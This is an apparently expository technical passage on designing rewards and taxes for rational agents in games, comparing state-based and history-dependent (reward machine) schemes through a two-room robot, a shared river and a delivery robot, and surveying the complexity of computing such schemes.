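State-based rewards could not implement the hub specification because the robot had to keep leaving the hub. If it may wait there instead, a discounting robot that earns most in the hub never uses either exit, so it never repeats one. This satisfies the specification, but the robot does little useful work. If the designer also requires the robot to keep making trips, this cautious solution is ruled out and memory is needed again. Under mean payoff, caution does not help in either example, because the robot can break the rule once and then wait without lowering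 its payoff.

### Players whose utilities register a single event

A finite stretch of play does not affect a player's mean payoff, because the payoff is a long-run average of rewards. *Incentive Design for Rational Agents* (Hyland, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2024) studies players whose utility can depend on earlier events, because it is the value of a formula in a quantitative version of temporal logic. One might expect such players to make history-dependent schemes unnecessary.

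In this logic a basic fact has a value between −1 and 1 in each state, instead of being true or false. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" changes the sign. "Eventually u" is the highest value that u takes during the run, and "always u" is the lowest. The designer controls certain variables, such as tax rates, and can set them only in fixed increments. A static scheme sets them based on the current state, while a dynamic scheme uses the whole history.

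A player with the utility "always u" cares only about its worst step, so a single bad step lowers its utility permanently. The rewards in the two-room game fit the scale if they are all divided by 10. If the player then gets 0.6 in g and 0.5 in b, a run that stays in g has utility 0.6, and a run that visits b even once has utility 0.5. A state-based scheme therefore strongly implements "never b" for this player when the doors are open.

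The main example in the 2024 paper is a river that two firms share with a village downstream. At each step, a firm either cleans its waste water, for a utility of 0.2, or discharges it untreated, for a utility of 0.4. Contamination rises by one unit if both firms discharge, stays the same if one does, and falls by one unit if both clean, though never below zero. If contamination reaches k units, the river is permanently ruined. Each firm's goal is "always utility minus tax". Without taxes, it is an equilibrium for both firms to discharge at every step, which ruins the river after k steps.

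The regulator wants the water quality to be perfect at all times. The river starts clean, so the two firms must never discharge in the same step. Each state of the game records the actions that led to it, so even a state-based tax can target a firm that has just discharged. Suppose the regulator charges firm 1 a tax of 0.6 whenever it discharges. A single discharge then gives firm 1 a payoff of −0.2 or lower in its worst step, which it can avoid by always cleaning. Firm 1 therefore always cleans in every equilibrium, and the river stays clean. If the firms cared about their mean payoff instead of their worst step, the same tax would allow an equilibrium in which both discharge once, both clean once, and firm 1 cleans from then on.

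Hyland and colleagues object to a static tax because taxing one firm may seem unfair, and taxing both reduces their profits unnecessarily, since the river can absorb one firm's waste. They propose a dynamic scheme that taxes the firms alternately, so that they can take turns discharging. This is the paper's only demonstration that dynamic schemes are more powerful than static ones, and it concerns fairness and efficiency, because a static tax already protects the river.

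The firms' formal goals do not reflect the gain in efficiency, either. Apart from the start state, where its utility is 0, a firm that discharges every second step has a lowest utility of 0.2, the same as a firm that always cleans. Only its average utility is higher, at 0.3 instead of 0.2.

A stricter specification makes the example separate state-based rewards from history-dependent ones. Suppose the regulator requires that exactly one firm discharges at every step and that no firm discharges twice in a row. This is the hub specification with two firms in place of two exits.

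Suppose some state-based tax has an equilibrium in which the firms take turns. Consider a new run in which the firms follow this equilibrium for two steps, so that each has discharged once and cleaned once, and then revisit the same two states in any order, for example with firm 1 discharging three times in a row. Each firm's worst step is unchanged because the tax depends only on the state. No firm can gain by deviating after the second step, because later steps cannot improve a worst step that has already happened. The original strategies deter earlier deviations. The new run is therefore also an equilibrium outcome, and it violates the specification.

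A dynamic tax succeeds by tracking whose turn it is and charging 1 to any firm that cleans or discharges out of turn. A firm that always complies gets a payoff of at least 0, whatever the other firm does, while a firm that fails to comply even once gets −0.6 or less. Both firms therefore comply in every equilibrium. So even when players remember a single bad step forever, a memoryless scheme cannot always distinguish that step from the others.

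How well static schemes can protect the river depends on the definition of "static". In the 2026 thesis, Hyland repeats the river example but defines a static scheme more narrowly, as one that sets the same values throughout the game, whatever the state. A firm then pays the same tax whether it cleans or discharges, so the ruinous equilibrium remains. Under this definition, static schemes cannot protect the river at all, and the gap between static and dynamic schemes is wider.

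### Why weak implementation needs no memory

All of these failures concern strong implementation. Memory adds nothing to weak implementation if players put their logical goals before their costs. Hyland and colleagues proved this in 2023 by comparing every taxed game with a version of the game in which all costs are zero.

Taxes cannot create new equilibria, because every equilibrium of a taxed game is also an equilibrium of the cost-free game. In a taxed equilibrium, a player who misses its goal cannot reach it by changing only its own strategy. If it could, it would do so however high the tax. A player who achieves its goal would have nothing to gain by changing strategy if costs were removed.

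Under a state-based tax that equalizes all costs, players choose as they would in the cost-free game. Every equilibrium that any scheme could have is therefore also an equilibrium under this tax. So if a history-dependent scheme has at least one equilibrium that satisfies the specification, the tax does too.

Strong implementation is harder because the designer has to remove some equilibria and keep others. In the two-room game, a state-based scheme can remove the run g, b, g, g, … by giving a higher reward in b than in g. But this also removes g, g, g, …, which has the same loop. Hyland notes that, in general, a scheme that removes all the bad equilibria may have to remove all the good ones too. With memory, the designer can remove the bad equilibria and keep the good ones.

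Even history-dependent taxes cannot remove every bad equilibrium. Hyland describes a game in which two players share the goal of visiting two places in strict alternation, and can begin with either. The two possible runs use the same states and actions equally often, so no state-based tax can tax one run more than the other. A history-dependent tax can, for instance by charging both players forever if they begin with the second place. Beginning there is still an equilibrium, because a player who deviates alone breaks the alternation and misses its goal, and avoiding a tax never makes up for missing the goal.

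A budget changes the conclusion about weak implementation, because it may be too small to make all the rewards equal. Bonuses that depend on history can then require a smaller total than state-based ones. Suppose the hub robot has a third exit, north, worth 1 per visit, while the hub and the other two exits are worth nothing. The designer wants at least one optimal run to alternate between east and west. With state-based bonuses, east and west must be worth the same, or the robot would do better by using only one of them, and each must be worth at least 1 to compete with north. A bonus in the hub doesn't help, because it raises the value of all three exits equally. The smallest total bonus is therefore 2 units.

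A history-dependent scheme can instead give a bonus of 1 in the hub as long as the robot has alternated between east and west. Alternating then earns 1 every two steps, as much as going north every time, so alternating is optimal. If the budget counts the highest bonus the scheme ever offers in each state, this scheme uses 1 unit instead of 2.

### The cases side by side

The table covers the examples above, which all have one player except the two river games. The designer can choose any state-based scheme and has no budget limit. "Worst step" refers to players with the utility "always u".

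| Specification | Payoff | Weak or strong | Possible with state-based rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never b, doors open | Mean | Weak | Yes, with at least 5 in g |
| Never b, doors open | Mean | Strong | No |
| Never b, doors open | Discounted | Strong | Yes, with more than 5 in g |
| Never b, doors open | Worst step | Strong | Yes |
| Never b, door of b locks for good | Mean | Strong | Yes, with 6 in g |
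| Never b, a torn seal records the visit | Mean | Strong | Yes, with 6 in g while the seal is intact |
| Infinitely often g | Mean | Strong | Yes, with 6 in g |
| Both hub exits infinitely often | Mean or discounted | Strong | No |
| Never the same exit twice running, no waiting | Mean or discounted | Weak | Yes, with equal rewards |
| Never the same exit twice running, no waiting | Mean or discounted | Strong | No |
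| Never the same exit twice running, waiting allowed | Discounted | Strong | Yes, but the robot never leaves the hub |
| Never b after a, doors open | Discounted | Strong | Yes, for example by keeping the robot in g |
| Never b after a, doors open | Mean | Strong | No |
| River always clean | Worst step | Strong | Yes, by taxing one firm |
| Firms take turns discharging | Worst step | Strong | No |

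## How a finite-state machine makes rewards depend on history

A paper seal across the door of room b makes "never b" enforceable, because a torn seal shows that the robot has been inside. A designer who cannot alter the rooms can keep the same record in a finite-state machine that tracks the run and sets the rewards.

### Building the machine

The designer first turns the safety specification into an automaton that detects bad prefixes. An automaton is a finite-state machine without output, which reads the run one arena state at a time. As soon as it has read a bad prefix, it enters a "violated" state and stays there, because no continuation can repair a bad prefix. Such an automaton exists for every safety specification expressible in linear temporal logic. For "never b", it has two states, "clean" and "marked" (the violated state), and it moves from clean to marked when it reads b.

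Attaching payments to this automaton makes it a reward machine. Najib and Perelli define a reward machine for n players as a finite set Q of internal states, a starting state $q_0$ and two functions:

$$\delta: Q \times S \to Q, \qquad \tau: Q \times S \to \mathbb{N}^n$$

Here S is the set of arena states. When the play is in s and the machine is in q, player $i$ receives $\tau_i(q,s)$, a nonnegative integer, and the machine then moves to $\delta(q,s)$. In the two-room game, the designer can give a reward of 6 in g while the machine is clean and 0 otherwise.

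Finally, the designer combines the machine with the arena. A state of this product is a pair (s, q) of an arena state and a machine state, and player $i$'s total reward there is $w_i(s) + \tau_i(q,s)$. The players have the same actions as before, and q changes automatically. The two-room game now has four states.

| Room and record | Original reward | Bonus | Total | Next record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
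| g, clean | 0 | 6 | 6 | clean |
| b, clean | 5 | 0 | 5 | marked |
| g, marked | 0 | 0 | 0 | marked |
| b, marked | 5 | 0 | 5 | marked |

The total reward depends only on the current state of the product, so results about state-based rewards apply to the product. The robot averages 6 if it always stays in g and at most 5 if it ever enters b. The only optimal run is therefore g, g, g, …, so the machine strongly implements "never b".

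The construction works for a single player whenever a finite automaton detects the bad prefixes and some run satisfies the specification. Let M be a number greater than every original reward. The machine raises the reward at each step to M until a bad prefix occurs, and adds nothing from that step on. A run that satisfies the specification then has mean payoff M, which is higher than that of any run that violates it. The same comparison holds for discounted payoff.

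This machine also makes every permitted run optimal, which state-based rewards often cannot do. For example, suppose the robot must never enter the clean room b after it has been in the workshop a. A machine with three states ("not yet in a", "has been in a" and "violated") can give the same reward in all three rooms until the robot breaks this rule. So the robot can use the clean room every day, and later use the workshop every day, without losing any reward.

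Bonuses can be expensive, since the designer of the two-room game pays 6 at every step. A tax machine that charges nothing until the robot visits b, and 6 per step in both rooms after that, can achieve the same result at no cost to either side. A robot that has visited b can average at most −1 per step, by staying in b, while one that always stays in g gets 0, so the robot stays in g and never pays the tax. This assumes that it cannot leave the game to escape the tax.

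### Alternating between two exits

State-based rewards cannot guarantee that the hub robot never takes the same exit twice in a row, but a reward machine with four states can. The states are "no trip yet", "last trip east", "last trip west" and "violated". The machine stays in its current state when it reads the hub. It moves to "violated" when it reads "east" after an eastward trip or "west" after a westward one.

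The arena has three states (the hub and its two sides), so the product has twelve. The hub appears in several versions, including "hub, last trip east" and "hub, last trip west". If the original rewards are all 0, the designer can give a reward of 1 per step until the robot repeats an exit, and 0 afterwards. The robot's long-run average reward is then 1 if it always alternates exits and 0 if it ever repeats one.

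In the product, the hub states record the direction of the last trip, so the robot can follow the rule with a memoryless strategy that goes west from "hub, last trip east" and east from "hub, last trip west". In the original arena, this strategy needs memory because both of these states are the same hub.

If the robot may wait in the hub, rewarding every permitted step also rewards waiting. The designer can instead give a reward of 1 each time the robot arrives on the side opposite its previous arrival and 0 for waiting, while keeping the permanent "violated" state. Every optimal run then keeps making trips forever and never takes the same exit twice in a row.

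### What the machine must observe when there are several players

With several players, a machine can raise everyone's reward to M until a violation and add nothing afterwards. Every run that satisfies the specification is then an equilibrium outcome, since nobody can get more than M. The machine also guarantees strong implementation if, for every combination of strategies that leads to a violation, at least one player could have prevented it alone, because that player would have gained by doing so.

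This condition fails in the game where two players stay in g only if both press x. A machine that reads only the arena's states produces the same rewards whether one player or both press y, so always pressing y remains an equilibrium under every such machine.

Hyland and colleagues' machine reads the players' actions instead. It can tax each player heavily at every step from the first time that player presses y. If the tax exceeds any difference in the room rewards, each player does better by never pressing y, whatever the other does. Both then always press x, and the pair stays in g. To guarantee this under mean payoff, the machine has to record which player pressed y, not only that someone did.

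### Why the punishment must be permanent

Memory alone does not solve the problem of the brief visit. Suppose the designer suspends the bonus for 100 steps after a visit to b and then restores it. The robot can enter b, stay there during the suspension, and return to g when the bonus resumes. It loses 1 unit during the first visit and in each of the next 100 steps, or 101 in total, but its long-run average remains 6.

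A fine that lasts for only a fixed number of steps fails for the same reason, however large it is. In general, if a single player cares about mean payoff, a reward machine strongly implements a safety specification only if every bad prefix lowers the best average the player can still reach.

The lasting loss can be small. In the two-room game it is 1 per step, the difference between 6 and 5. The designer could also ignore the first three visits and permanently withdraw the bonus after the fourth, but that would guarantee only "at most three visits".

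Hyland writes that a history-dependent scheme can "permanently escalate the taxes" after a violation. With a finite machine, this means moving to a higher tax level and staying there. Taxes that kept rising without limit would need infinitely many internal states, because a finite machine has only finitely many outputs.

One alternative is to keep the long-run average reward and give up safety specifications. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) considers only "absolute liveness" specifications, which no finite beginning of a run can violate. The paper contrasts this approach with earlier methods that discount rewards and periodically reset the environment. If a reset also clears the reward machine, a punishment meant to be permanent ends with the episode, so these methods can guarantee safety only within each episode.

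### What happens when players make mistakes

Permanent punishment works badly if players make mistakes. Suppose that whenever the robot tries to go to g, it ends up in b with probability 0.001. The probability of at least one mistake within n steps is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n.$$

The robot eventually gets marked with probability 1, however careful it is. The probability that it has been marked is about 63% after 1,000 steps and 99.3% after 5,000. Once the bonus has stopped, g is worth 0 and b is worth 5, so the robot settles in b.

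The machine then gives the robot no reason to be careful even before the first mistake. A robot that tries to stay in g until it slips spends the rest of the run in b, so its mean payoff is 5, the same as if it had entered b deliberately at the first step. The difference between 6 and 5 lasts only for a finite time, so it does not affect the average.

The state-based bonus of 6 in g does better here. A robot with that bonus keeps trying to go to g and is in b for about one step in a thousand, with an average reward of 5.999. Neither scheme can guarantee "never b" when mistakes are unavoidable, but with the machine, the robot eventually stays in b permanently.

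A better machine would reduce the bonus after a violation instead of removing it. Suppose it pays 7 in g while the robot is clean and 6 in g once the robot is marked. Without mistakes, this still strongly implements "never b", since a robot that has visited b can average at most 6. With mistakes, the robot eventually becomes marked but still prefers g. A few deliberate visits to b would still not affect its average, but it would have no reason to settle there.

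### Discounting as a reply

A player who discounts future rewards does notice a temporary punishment. Suppose a player has one opportunity to break a rule and gain D, after which the machine lowers its reward by L for k steps. The punishment deters the violation if

$$D < L(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots + \gamma^k) = L\,\frac{\gamma(1-\gamma^k)}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.9, D = 5 and L = 1, the punishment must last at least eight steps. With γ = 0.8, even a permanent punishment of 1 per step lowers the player's discounted total by only 4, which is less than D, so the designer must increase L. The designer therefore has to know how patient the player is to choose a heavy enough punishment.

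For the hub rule, discounting makes the "violated" state unnecessary. The machine can store only the last exit, giving a reward of 1 for each arrival on the side opposite the previous one and 0 for a repeat. A discounting robot that repeats an exit loses a reward it cannot recover, so the machine strongly implements "never the same exit twice running". If the robot repeats an exit by mistake, it loses one reward and still has an incentive to alternate on the next trip. Under mean payoff, the same machine guarantees only that repeats eventually stop.

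Discounting also restores the incentive to be careful under permanent punishment. Suppose the robot that slips with probability 0.001 has γ = 0.9, and the machine pays 6 in g until the first visit to b. The rewards from step 1 onwards are worth about 53.9 to a robot that tries to stay in g, compared with 45 to one that enters b immediately. The first mistake will probably come so late that discounting makes the resulting loss small.

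But the robot still makes that mistake eventually, after 1,000 steps on average, and then stays in b. Discounting makes the robot give less weight to the distant future, but what happens then still matters to the designer. The designer therefore needs a punishment that is long enough to deter violations and leaves the robot a reason to obey the rule afterwards.

### The delivery robot

Najib and Perelli show that reward machines can be useful even when there is no safety specification to enforce. In their example, a robot carries goods from t to m through corridor l or corridor r. From either corridor it can go on to m or turn back to t, and from m it can only return to t. The robot starts at t and must move at every step. All four places are worth 0 to it.

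The designer gets 1 whenever the robot is at l, 2 whenever it is at m, and nothing at t or r. Payments to the robot reduce this value, and the designer can pay at most 1 per step. Gutierrez and colleagues instead limit the sum of the rewards promised across all states. Najib and Perelli judge a scheme by the designer's average net value in the worst equilibrium. Without payments this average is 0, because the robot may go back and forth between t and r forever. The designer wants to raise it by more than 1/2.

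The machine gives the robot a reward of 1 when it reaches m from l, and nothing when it reaches m from r. The robot's best loop is then t, l, m, which earns it 1 every three steps. In each loop, the designer receives 1 + 2 and gives the robot 1, so the average net value is 2/3 per step.

A larger machine can count deliveries and pay only for every second one. Six steps then bring the designer 6 and cost 1, for a net value of 5/6. If the designer pays for every k-th delivery, the net value is

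$$\frac{3k-1}{3k} = 1 - \frac{1}{3k}.$$

For k = 10 this is about 0.967. The designer can always do better by increasing k, so no machine is optimal. No scheme can reach exactly 1, because a robot whose average reward is zero has no reason to prefer this route. The calculation also assumes that the robot can't earn rewards elsewhere. If it could earn 0.1 per step elsewhere, the designer would have to reward at least every third delivery.

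This particular payment rule needs memory, because the machine must remember which corridor the robot used. Najib and Perelli write that the incentive itself is impossible without memory, but a one-state scheme can induce the same route. Suppose the designer pays 1 at l and 1 at m, which respects the limit of 1 per step. The robot then averages 2/3 on the loop t, l, m; 1/2 on t, l; 1/3 on t, r, m; and 0 on t, r. It therefore takes the same route, but the designer now pays 2 units per round, which leaves a net value of only 1/3.

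| Scheme | Robot's average pay | Designer's average net value |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, 1 for every delivery through l | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Memory, 1 for every second delivery through l | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| No memory, 1 at l and 1 at m | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| No memory, 0.1 at l and 0.1 at m | 1/15 | 14/15 |

There are 16 one-state schemes that pay either 0 or 1 in each place, and none guarantees the designer more than 1/3. The required improvement of more than 1/2 therefore needs memory in this model, because payments must be whole numbers. If the designer could pay 0.1 at l and 0.1 at m, the robot would still choose the loop t, l, m, and the designer's net value would be about 0.93. Paying for every k-th delivery lowers the average payment when the smallest nonzero payment is 1.

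Memory saves the designer money in this example, while in the two-room game it makes a guarantee possible. The delivery machine does not guarantee that the robot never enters corridor r, which is under maintenance, because the equilibria include runs that visit r any finite number of times before settling into t, l, m. To rule this out, the designer would need to stop all payments permanently after the first visit to r. The robot would then average 1/3 if it never used r and 0 if it did, and the designer's net value would still be 2/3.

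### Rules that need unlimited counting

A reward machine can distinguish only finitely many kinds of history. Suppose each visit to room a gives the robot one credit, each visit to b uses one, and the robot must never enter b without a credit. This is a safety specification, because entering b without a credit completes a bad prefix. A machine with N states cannot monitor this rule exactly. Among the histories with 0, 1, 2, …, N visits to a and none to b, at least two leave the machine in the same state. If the robot then visits b as many times as it has credits in the history with more visits to a, it obeys the rule after that history and breaks it after the other, but the machine ends in the same state in both cases.

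*Reward Machines* (2020) states that machines of this kind can distinguish histories only by a finite set of regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequences, alternatives and repetition. The paper's example is that they cannot count how often a state has been reached.

This does not always prevent strong implementation, because a designer can enforce a stricter rule. For example, a machine with 12 states can store up to ten credits and discard any extra. Every run that obeys the machine's rule also obeys the original one. However, a robot with 20 visits to a can make only ten visits to b before it has to earn more credits.

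Some safety specifications cannot be made stricter without ruling out every run. Suppose the robot must spend one step in g, one in b, two in g, one in b, three in g, and so on. Only one run satisfies this rule, and it never settles into a loop, so no finite-state strategy can produce it. Even weak implementation is therefore impossible when the players have finite memory.

Researchers have extended reward machines to handle more complicated histories. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters, so a single machine can store any number of credits. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack, a list whose items can be added or removed only at one end. With a stack, the machine can check, for instance, that a robot closes doors in the reverse of the order it opened them. Unlimited counters and stacks make the product with the arena infinite, so results that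 rely on a finite game no longer apply directly.

### Equilibria that no tax can remove

More memory does not help when players rank their goals above all costs, as they do in the model of Hyland and colleagues. They show that an equilibrium survives every history-dependent tax exactly when every player achieves its goal and would miss it by unilaterally changing strategy in any way that changes the run.

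Removing a whole set of equilibria is harder than removing each one separately, because the taxes have to be consistent with each other. Hyland and colleagues study this with a deviation graph, whose nodes are combinations of strategies, one per player. An arrow leads from one combination to another if a single player can make the change, the change alters the run, and that player does not lose a goal it was achieving. A tax could make each such change profitable.

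Their elimination theorem says that history-dependent taxes can remove a finite set of strategy combinations if and only if there is a finite deviation graph with two properties:

- every combination in the set has an arrow leading out of it, and
- every cycle of arrows involves at least two players.

Here, a cycle is a path that returns to the same run, and so to the same taxes, even if different strategies produce that run.

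To see why the number of players in a cycle matters, suppose one player chooses left or right at the first step and nothing afterwards affects its goal. A tax can make either choice better than the other, but one of them must remain optimal. Removing both would require a cycle that involves only this player, who would have to prefer each run to the other.

Now suppose two players each choose left or right. The designer taxes player 1 forever if their choices differ and player 2 forever if they match. Whatever they choose, the taxed player could have avoided the tax by choosing the other side, so none of the four outcomes is an equilibrium. These profitable changes form a cycle, but the players take turns making them, so neither has circular preferences.

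The proof that the two properties are sufficient builds a machine that follows each run in the graph until that run differs from the others, then applies a separate level of tax to it. For each player, the tax falls along every chain of that player's arrows. The steps between levels are larger than any difference in the original costs, so each arrow becomes a profitable change for that player. If one player's arrows alone formed a cycle, the tax would have to fall at every step and still return to its starting level, which is impossible.

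Hyland and colleagues use this idea to state that a history-dependent tax can strongly implement a specification if and only if some scheme weakly implements it and taxes can remove all the bad equilibria of the cost-free game. A bad equilibrium is one whose run violates the specification. For example, in Hyland's game where two players must visit two places in strict alternation, the equilibrium that begins in the second place has no arrow leading out, so no tax can remove it.

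The elimination theorem covers finite sets, but the set of bad equilibria is usually infinite, so the two results do not fit together completely. In a two-room game without costs, for instance, a robot could first visit b after any number of steps. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and point out that the problem disappears if players can use only finitely many strategies, as when the designer knows a limit on their memory. Without such a limit, they write, a suitable tax scheme might need infinite memory.

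An infinite set of strategies can also lack a best one. Suppose a robot's goal is to visit g infinitely often, and the designer taxes each step in g but not in b. Visiting g every hundredth step is better for the robot than visiting it every tenth step, and every thousandth is better still. No finite-state strategy is optimal, so the tax removes every equilibrium in this one-player game. The arrows from each strategy to a better one form an endless chain without a cycle, which is impossible in a finite graph.

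The 2026 thesis adds a lemma that fills in a step of the earlier proof. The lemma shows that if taxes can remove a finite set of strategy combinations, they can do so by taxing only the runs that those combinations produce. This helps the designer, who wants to leave the good equilibria untouched. But Hyland applies the lemma to the set of all bad equilibria without requiring that set to be finite, so the proof does not establish the theorem in the general case.

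The thesis also introduces an error in the final step of the proof. The 2023 paper adds taxes that equalize all the original costs, so that the good equilibria of the cost-free game remain equilibria. The thesis instead adds the same tax everywhere, which leaves the differences in cost unchanged. Restoring the 2023 formula corrects this error, but the problem with infinite sets remains. A general proof would have to show when a finite machine can separate infinitely many bad equilibria from the good ones, as a machine with two internal states can in the two-room game.

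## How hard it is to compute a reward scheme

A designer can find a reward scheme for the two-room game by hand, but a game with several players and hundreds of states needs an algorithm. The algorithm's running time may grow quickly with the size of the game and the specification. Computer scientists describe this growth by placing the problem in a complexity class, which bounds the time or memory needed for the hardest inputs of each size.

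- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as $n^2$ steps for an input of length n.
- NP contains the problems where every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. In coNP, every "no" answer has one.
- $\Delta_2^P$ contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it can also get instant answers to NP questions.
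- $\Sigma_2^P$, on the second level of the "polynomial hierarchy", contains questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, this easily checked condition holds?"
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- 2EXPTIME allows a number of steps like $2^{2^n}$, and 3EXPTIME adds one more exponential. For n = 5, the first is about 4.3 billion and the second has more than a billion digits.

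A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. No one has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem or proved that none exists. 2EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, nor even a singly exponential one.

The known results are for four game models: the mean-payoff games of Gutierrez and colleagues with a total budget, those of Najib and Perelli with a limit per step, and two models by Hyland and colleagues, one from 2023 in which players put goals before costs and one from 2024 with quantitative goals.

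| Players and limits | Designer's aim | Equilibria | State-based schemes | History-dependent schemes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean payoff, total budget | Any temporal specification | Some | PSPACE-complete | Algorithm does not carry over |
| Mean payoff, total budget | Any temporal specification | All | PSPACE-complete | Algorithm does not carry over |
| Mean payoff, total budget | GR(1) specification | Some | NP-complete | Algorithm does not carry over |
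| Mean payoff, total budget | GR(1) specification | All | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | Algorithm does not carry over |
| Mean payoff, limit per step | Higher net value, approximately | Best | coNP-hard | coNP-hard, in $\Delta_2^P$ |
| Mean payoff, limit per step | Higher net value, approximately | Worst | NP-hard | NP-hard, upper bound in doubt |
| Goal first, then costs | Any temporal specification | Some | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
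| Goal first, then costs | Any temporal specification | All | 2EXPTIME-hard | 2EXPTIME-hard, no upper bound in the 2023 paper |
| Quantitative goals, taxes in fixed steps | Quantitative formula above a threshold | Some | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Quantitative goals, taxes in fixed steps | Quantitative formula above a threshold | All | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-hard, in 3EXPTIME |

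Only comparisons within a row show how memory affects complexity. The jump from PSPACE to 2EXPTIME further down comes from the players' goals. With temporal-logic goals, deciding whether a game has an equilibrium is 2EXPTIME-complete even without costs or taxes.

### Guessing a state-based scheme and checking it

A state-based scheme divides at most β units of reward among m places, one for each pair of a player and a state. The formula that Gutierrez and colleagues give for the number of schemes simplifies to

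$$\binom{\beta+m}{m}.$$

The two-room game with a budget of 5 has $\binom{7}{2} = 21$ schemes. With two players, ten states and a budget of 10, m is 20 and there are 30,045,015 schemes. Raising the budget to 100 gives about $3 \times 10^{22}$.

Trying every reward scheme soon becomes impractical, but each scheme is only a list of m numbers, so a computer can write one down and check it. The algorithm for weak implementation works as follows.

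1. Guess a scheme within the budget. For each player, also guess a memoryless strategy that the others use to punish that player, and a state.
2. Add the scheme's rewards to the game.
3. For each player $i$, compute the highest mean payoff $z_i$ that the player can get from the guessed state while the others punish it.
4. Delete every step at which some player $i$ could deviate to a state worth more than $z_i$ to it.
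5. Look for a run in the remaining game that satisfies the specification and gives every player $i$ at least $z_i$.

Any run found in step 5 is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium, by the equilibrium condition for mean-payoff games. In the two-room game with "never b", the algorithm rejects a guessed bonus of 4 in g and accepts a bonus of 5.

Steps 2 to 4 take polynomial time. Step 5 is PSPACE-complete for general temporal logic, and so is the whole problem. It is in PSPACE because a computer can try the guesses one after another, reusing the same memory. It is PSPACE-hard even for a game with one player, no rewards and a budget of 0. Every run of such a game is an equilibrium outcome, so the problem is to decide whether the arena has a run that satisfies the formula. This is model checking, the standard problem of verifying a system against a specification, which is already PSPACE-complete.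 Choosing the rewards therefore does not move the problem into a higher complexity class.

For strong implementation, step 5 must check that some run meets the payoff conditions and that no run meeting them violates the specification. The published algorithm makes the second check only for the guessed values of $z_i$. An equilibrium that violates the specification may depend on different values, so a correct algorithm has to check every combination. This takes longer but still needs only polynomial memory, and the problem remains PSPACE-complete.

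The designer may also want the smallest sufficient budget. For weak implementation, Gutierrez and colleagues bound it by the sum over players of $z_i(|S|-1)$, where |S| is the number of states and $z_i$ is the most that player $i$ can get by deviating. In the two-room game this is 5 × 1 = 5, which equals the bonus required. If the bound is a million, binary search finds the smallest budget in about 20 runs of the algorithm. Requiring a minimum total payoff for the players, or a minimum for the worst-off player, leaves the problem in the same complexity class.

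### Why "infinitely often" is easier

GR(1) specifications are if-then statements about what happens infinitely often, so only the loop of a run matters and step 5 becomes much easier. Gutierrez and colleagues replace the search for a run by a linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities that a computer can solve in polynomial time. It has one variable $x_e$ for each transition e, which counts how often the loop uses e. The constraints require that:

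- the loop enters each state as often as it leaves it
- each player's average reward is at least $z_i$
- the loop visits the states that the specification requires, or avoids a set of states that one of its "if" conditions needs.

As published, these constraints also accept two separate loops that no run could combine into one. The algorithm can avoid this by guessing which transitions the loop uses and checking that they are connected, so weak implementation is still in NP. It is also NP-hard, because Ummels and Wojtczak proved that deciding whether a mean-payoff game has an equilibrium is NP-hard.

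Strong implementation is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. It asks whether there is a scheme under which every equilibrium is good, and questions of this form define the class. The hardness proof uses a game built from a logical formula with two groups of variables, x and y. The designer's bonuses set x, and player 2 sets y. Player 1 gets an average payoff of 1 if it can point to a part of the formula that makes the whole formula true, and can otherwise move to a "sink" worth 2/3. The designer wants player 1 to stay out of the sink, so it succeeds exactly when some choice of x makes the formula true for every y.

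These faster algorithms do not cover most safety specifications, because a violation may occur in the finite beginning of a run. They do apply in arenas that record a violation permanently. For example, if the door to b locks behind the robot, "never b" is equivalent to "infinitely often g", which is a GR(1) specification.

The product of the arena and an automaton that detects bad prefixes also keeps such a record. In this product, "never b" becomes "infinitely often clean", so the GR(1) algorithm applies. However, the game is larger, because the automaton for a complicated formula can have far more states than the formula has symbols. A "no" answer applies only to that automaton. With several players, a machine that records more, such as who caused the violation, might still succeed.

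### Turning the machine into a player

If the machine may have at most k internal states, a designer can still guess it, because its transitions and rewards fit into a finite table. Without a limit on the number of states, no finite search covers all the machines.

Najib and Perelli solve this problem by adding a player 0 to the game. At each step, player 0's action is a list of payments, one for each original player, totaling at most β. A strategy for player 0 is a reward machine, since both are finite-state machines that read the play and output payments. The new game's states include the latest payments, so the delivery robot's four places become eight states when the payment is 0 or 1. Player 0's payoff is the designer's value minus the payments.

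The original players must be in equilibrium given player 0's strategy, but player 0's strategy need not be optimal, because the designer commits to a machine in advance. The search through infinitely many machines thus becomes a search for equilibria in one finite game. That game can be large. With ten players and a limit of 10 units per step, there are 184,756 possible lists of payments. Najib and Perelli treat the limit as fixed, so this number grows only polynomially with the number of players.

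The algorithm then finds the designer's best or worst equilibrium value by binary search. Each step checks whether some equilibrium gives the designer a value in one half of the remaining range, which is an NP problem. The delivery designer's net value lies between −1 and 2, so 12 steps determine it to within 0.001.

Najib and Perelli conclude that one can decide in $\Delta_2^P$ whether some machine raises the designer's value by more than a given amount, up to a chosen error. This works for the best equilibrium because the designer wants the highest value over all machines and all their equilibria, and the search covers both at once.

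The upper bound for the worst equilibrium lacks a valid proof. The designer wants a machine whose worst equilibrium is as good as possible, but the published procedure takes the lowest value over all machines and equilibria, so it evaluates the worst machine. In the delivery robot example, this returns the wrong result. A machine that pays 1 at every step, whatever happens, leaves the robot free to go back and forth between t and r forever, for a net value of −1. The procedure therefore finds −1, compares it with 0 for no payments, and concludes that no machine gives the required improvement of more than 1/2, even though paying for each delivery through l guarantees 2/3.

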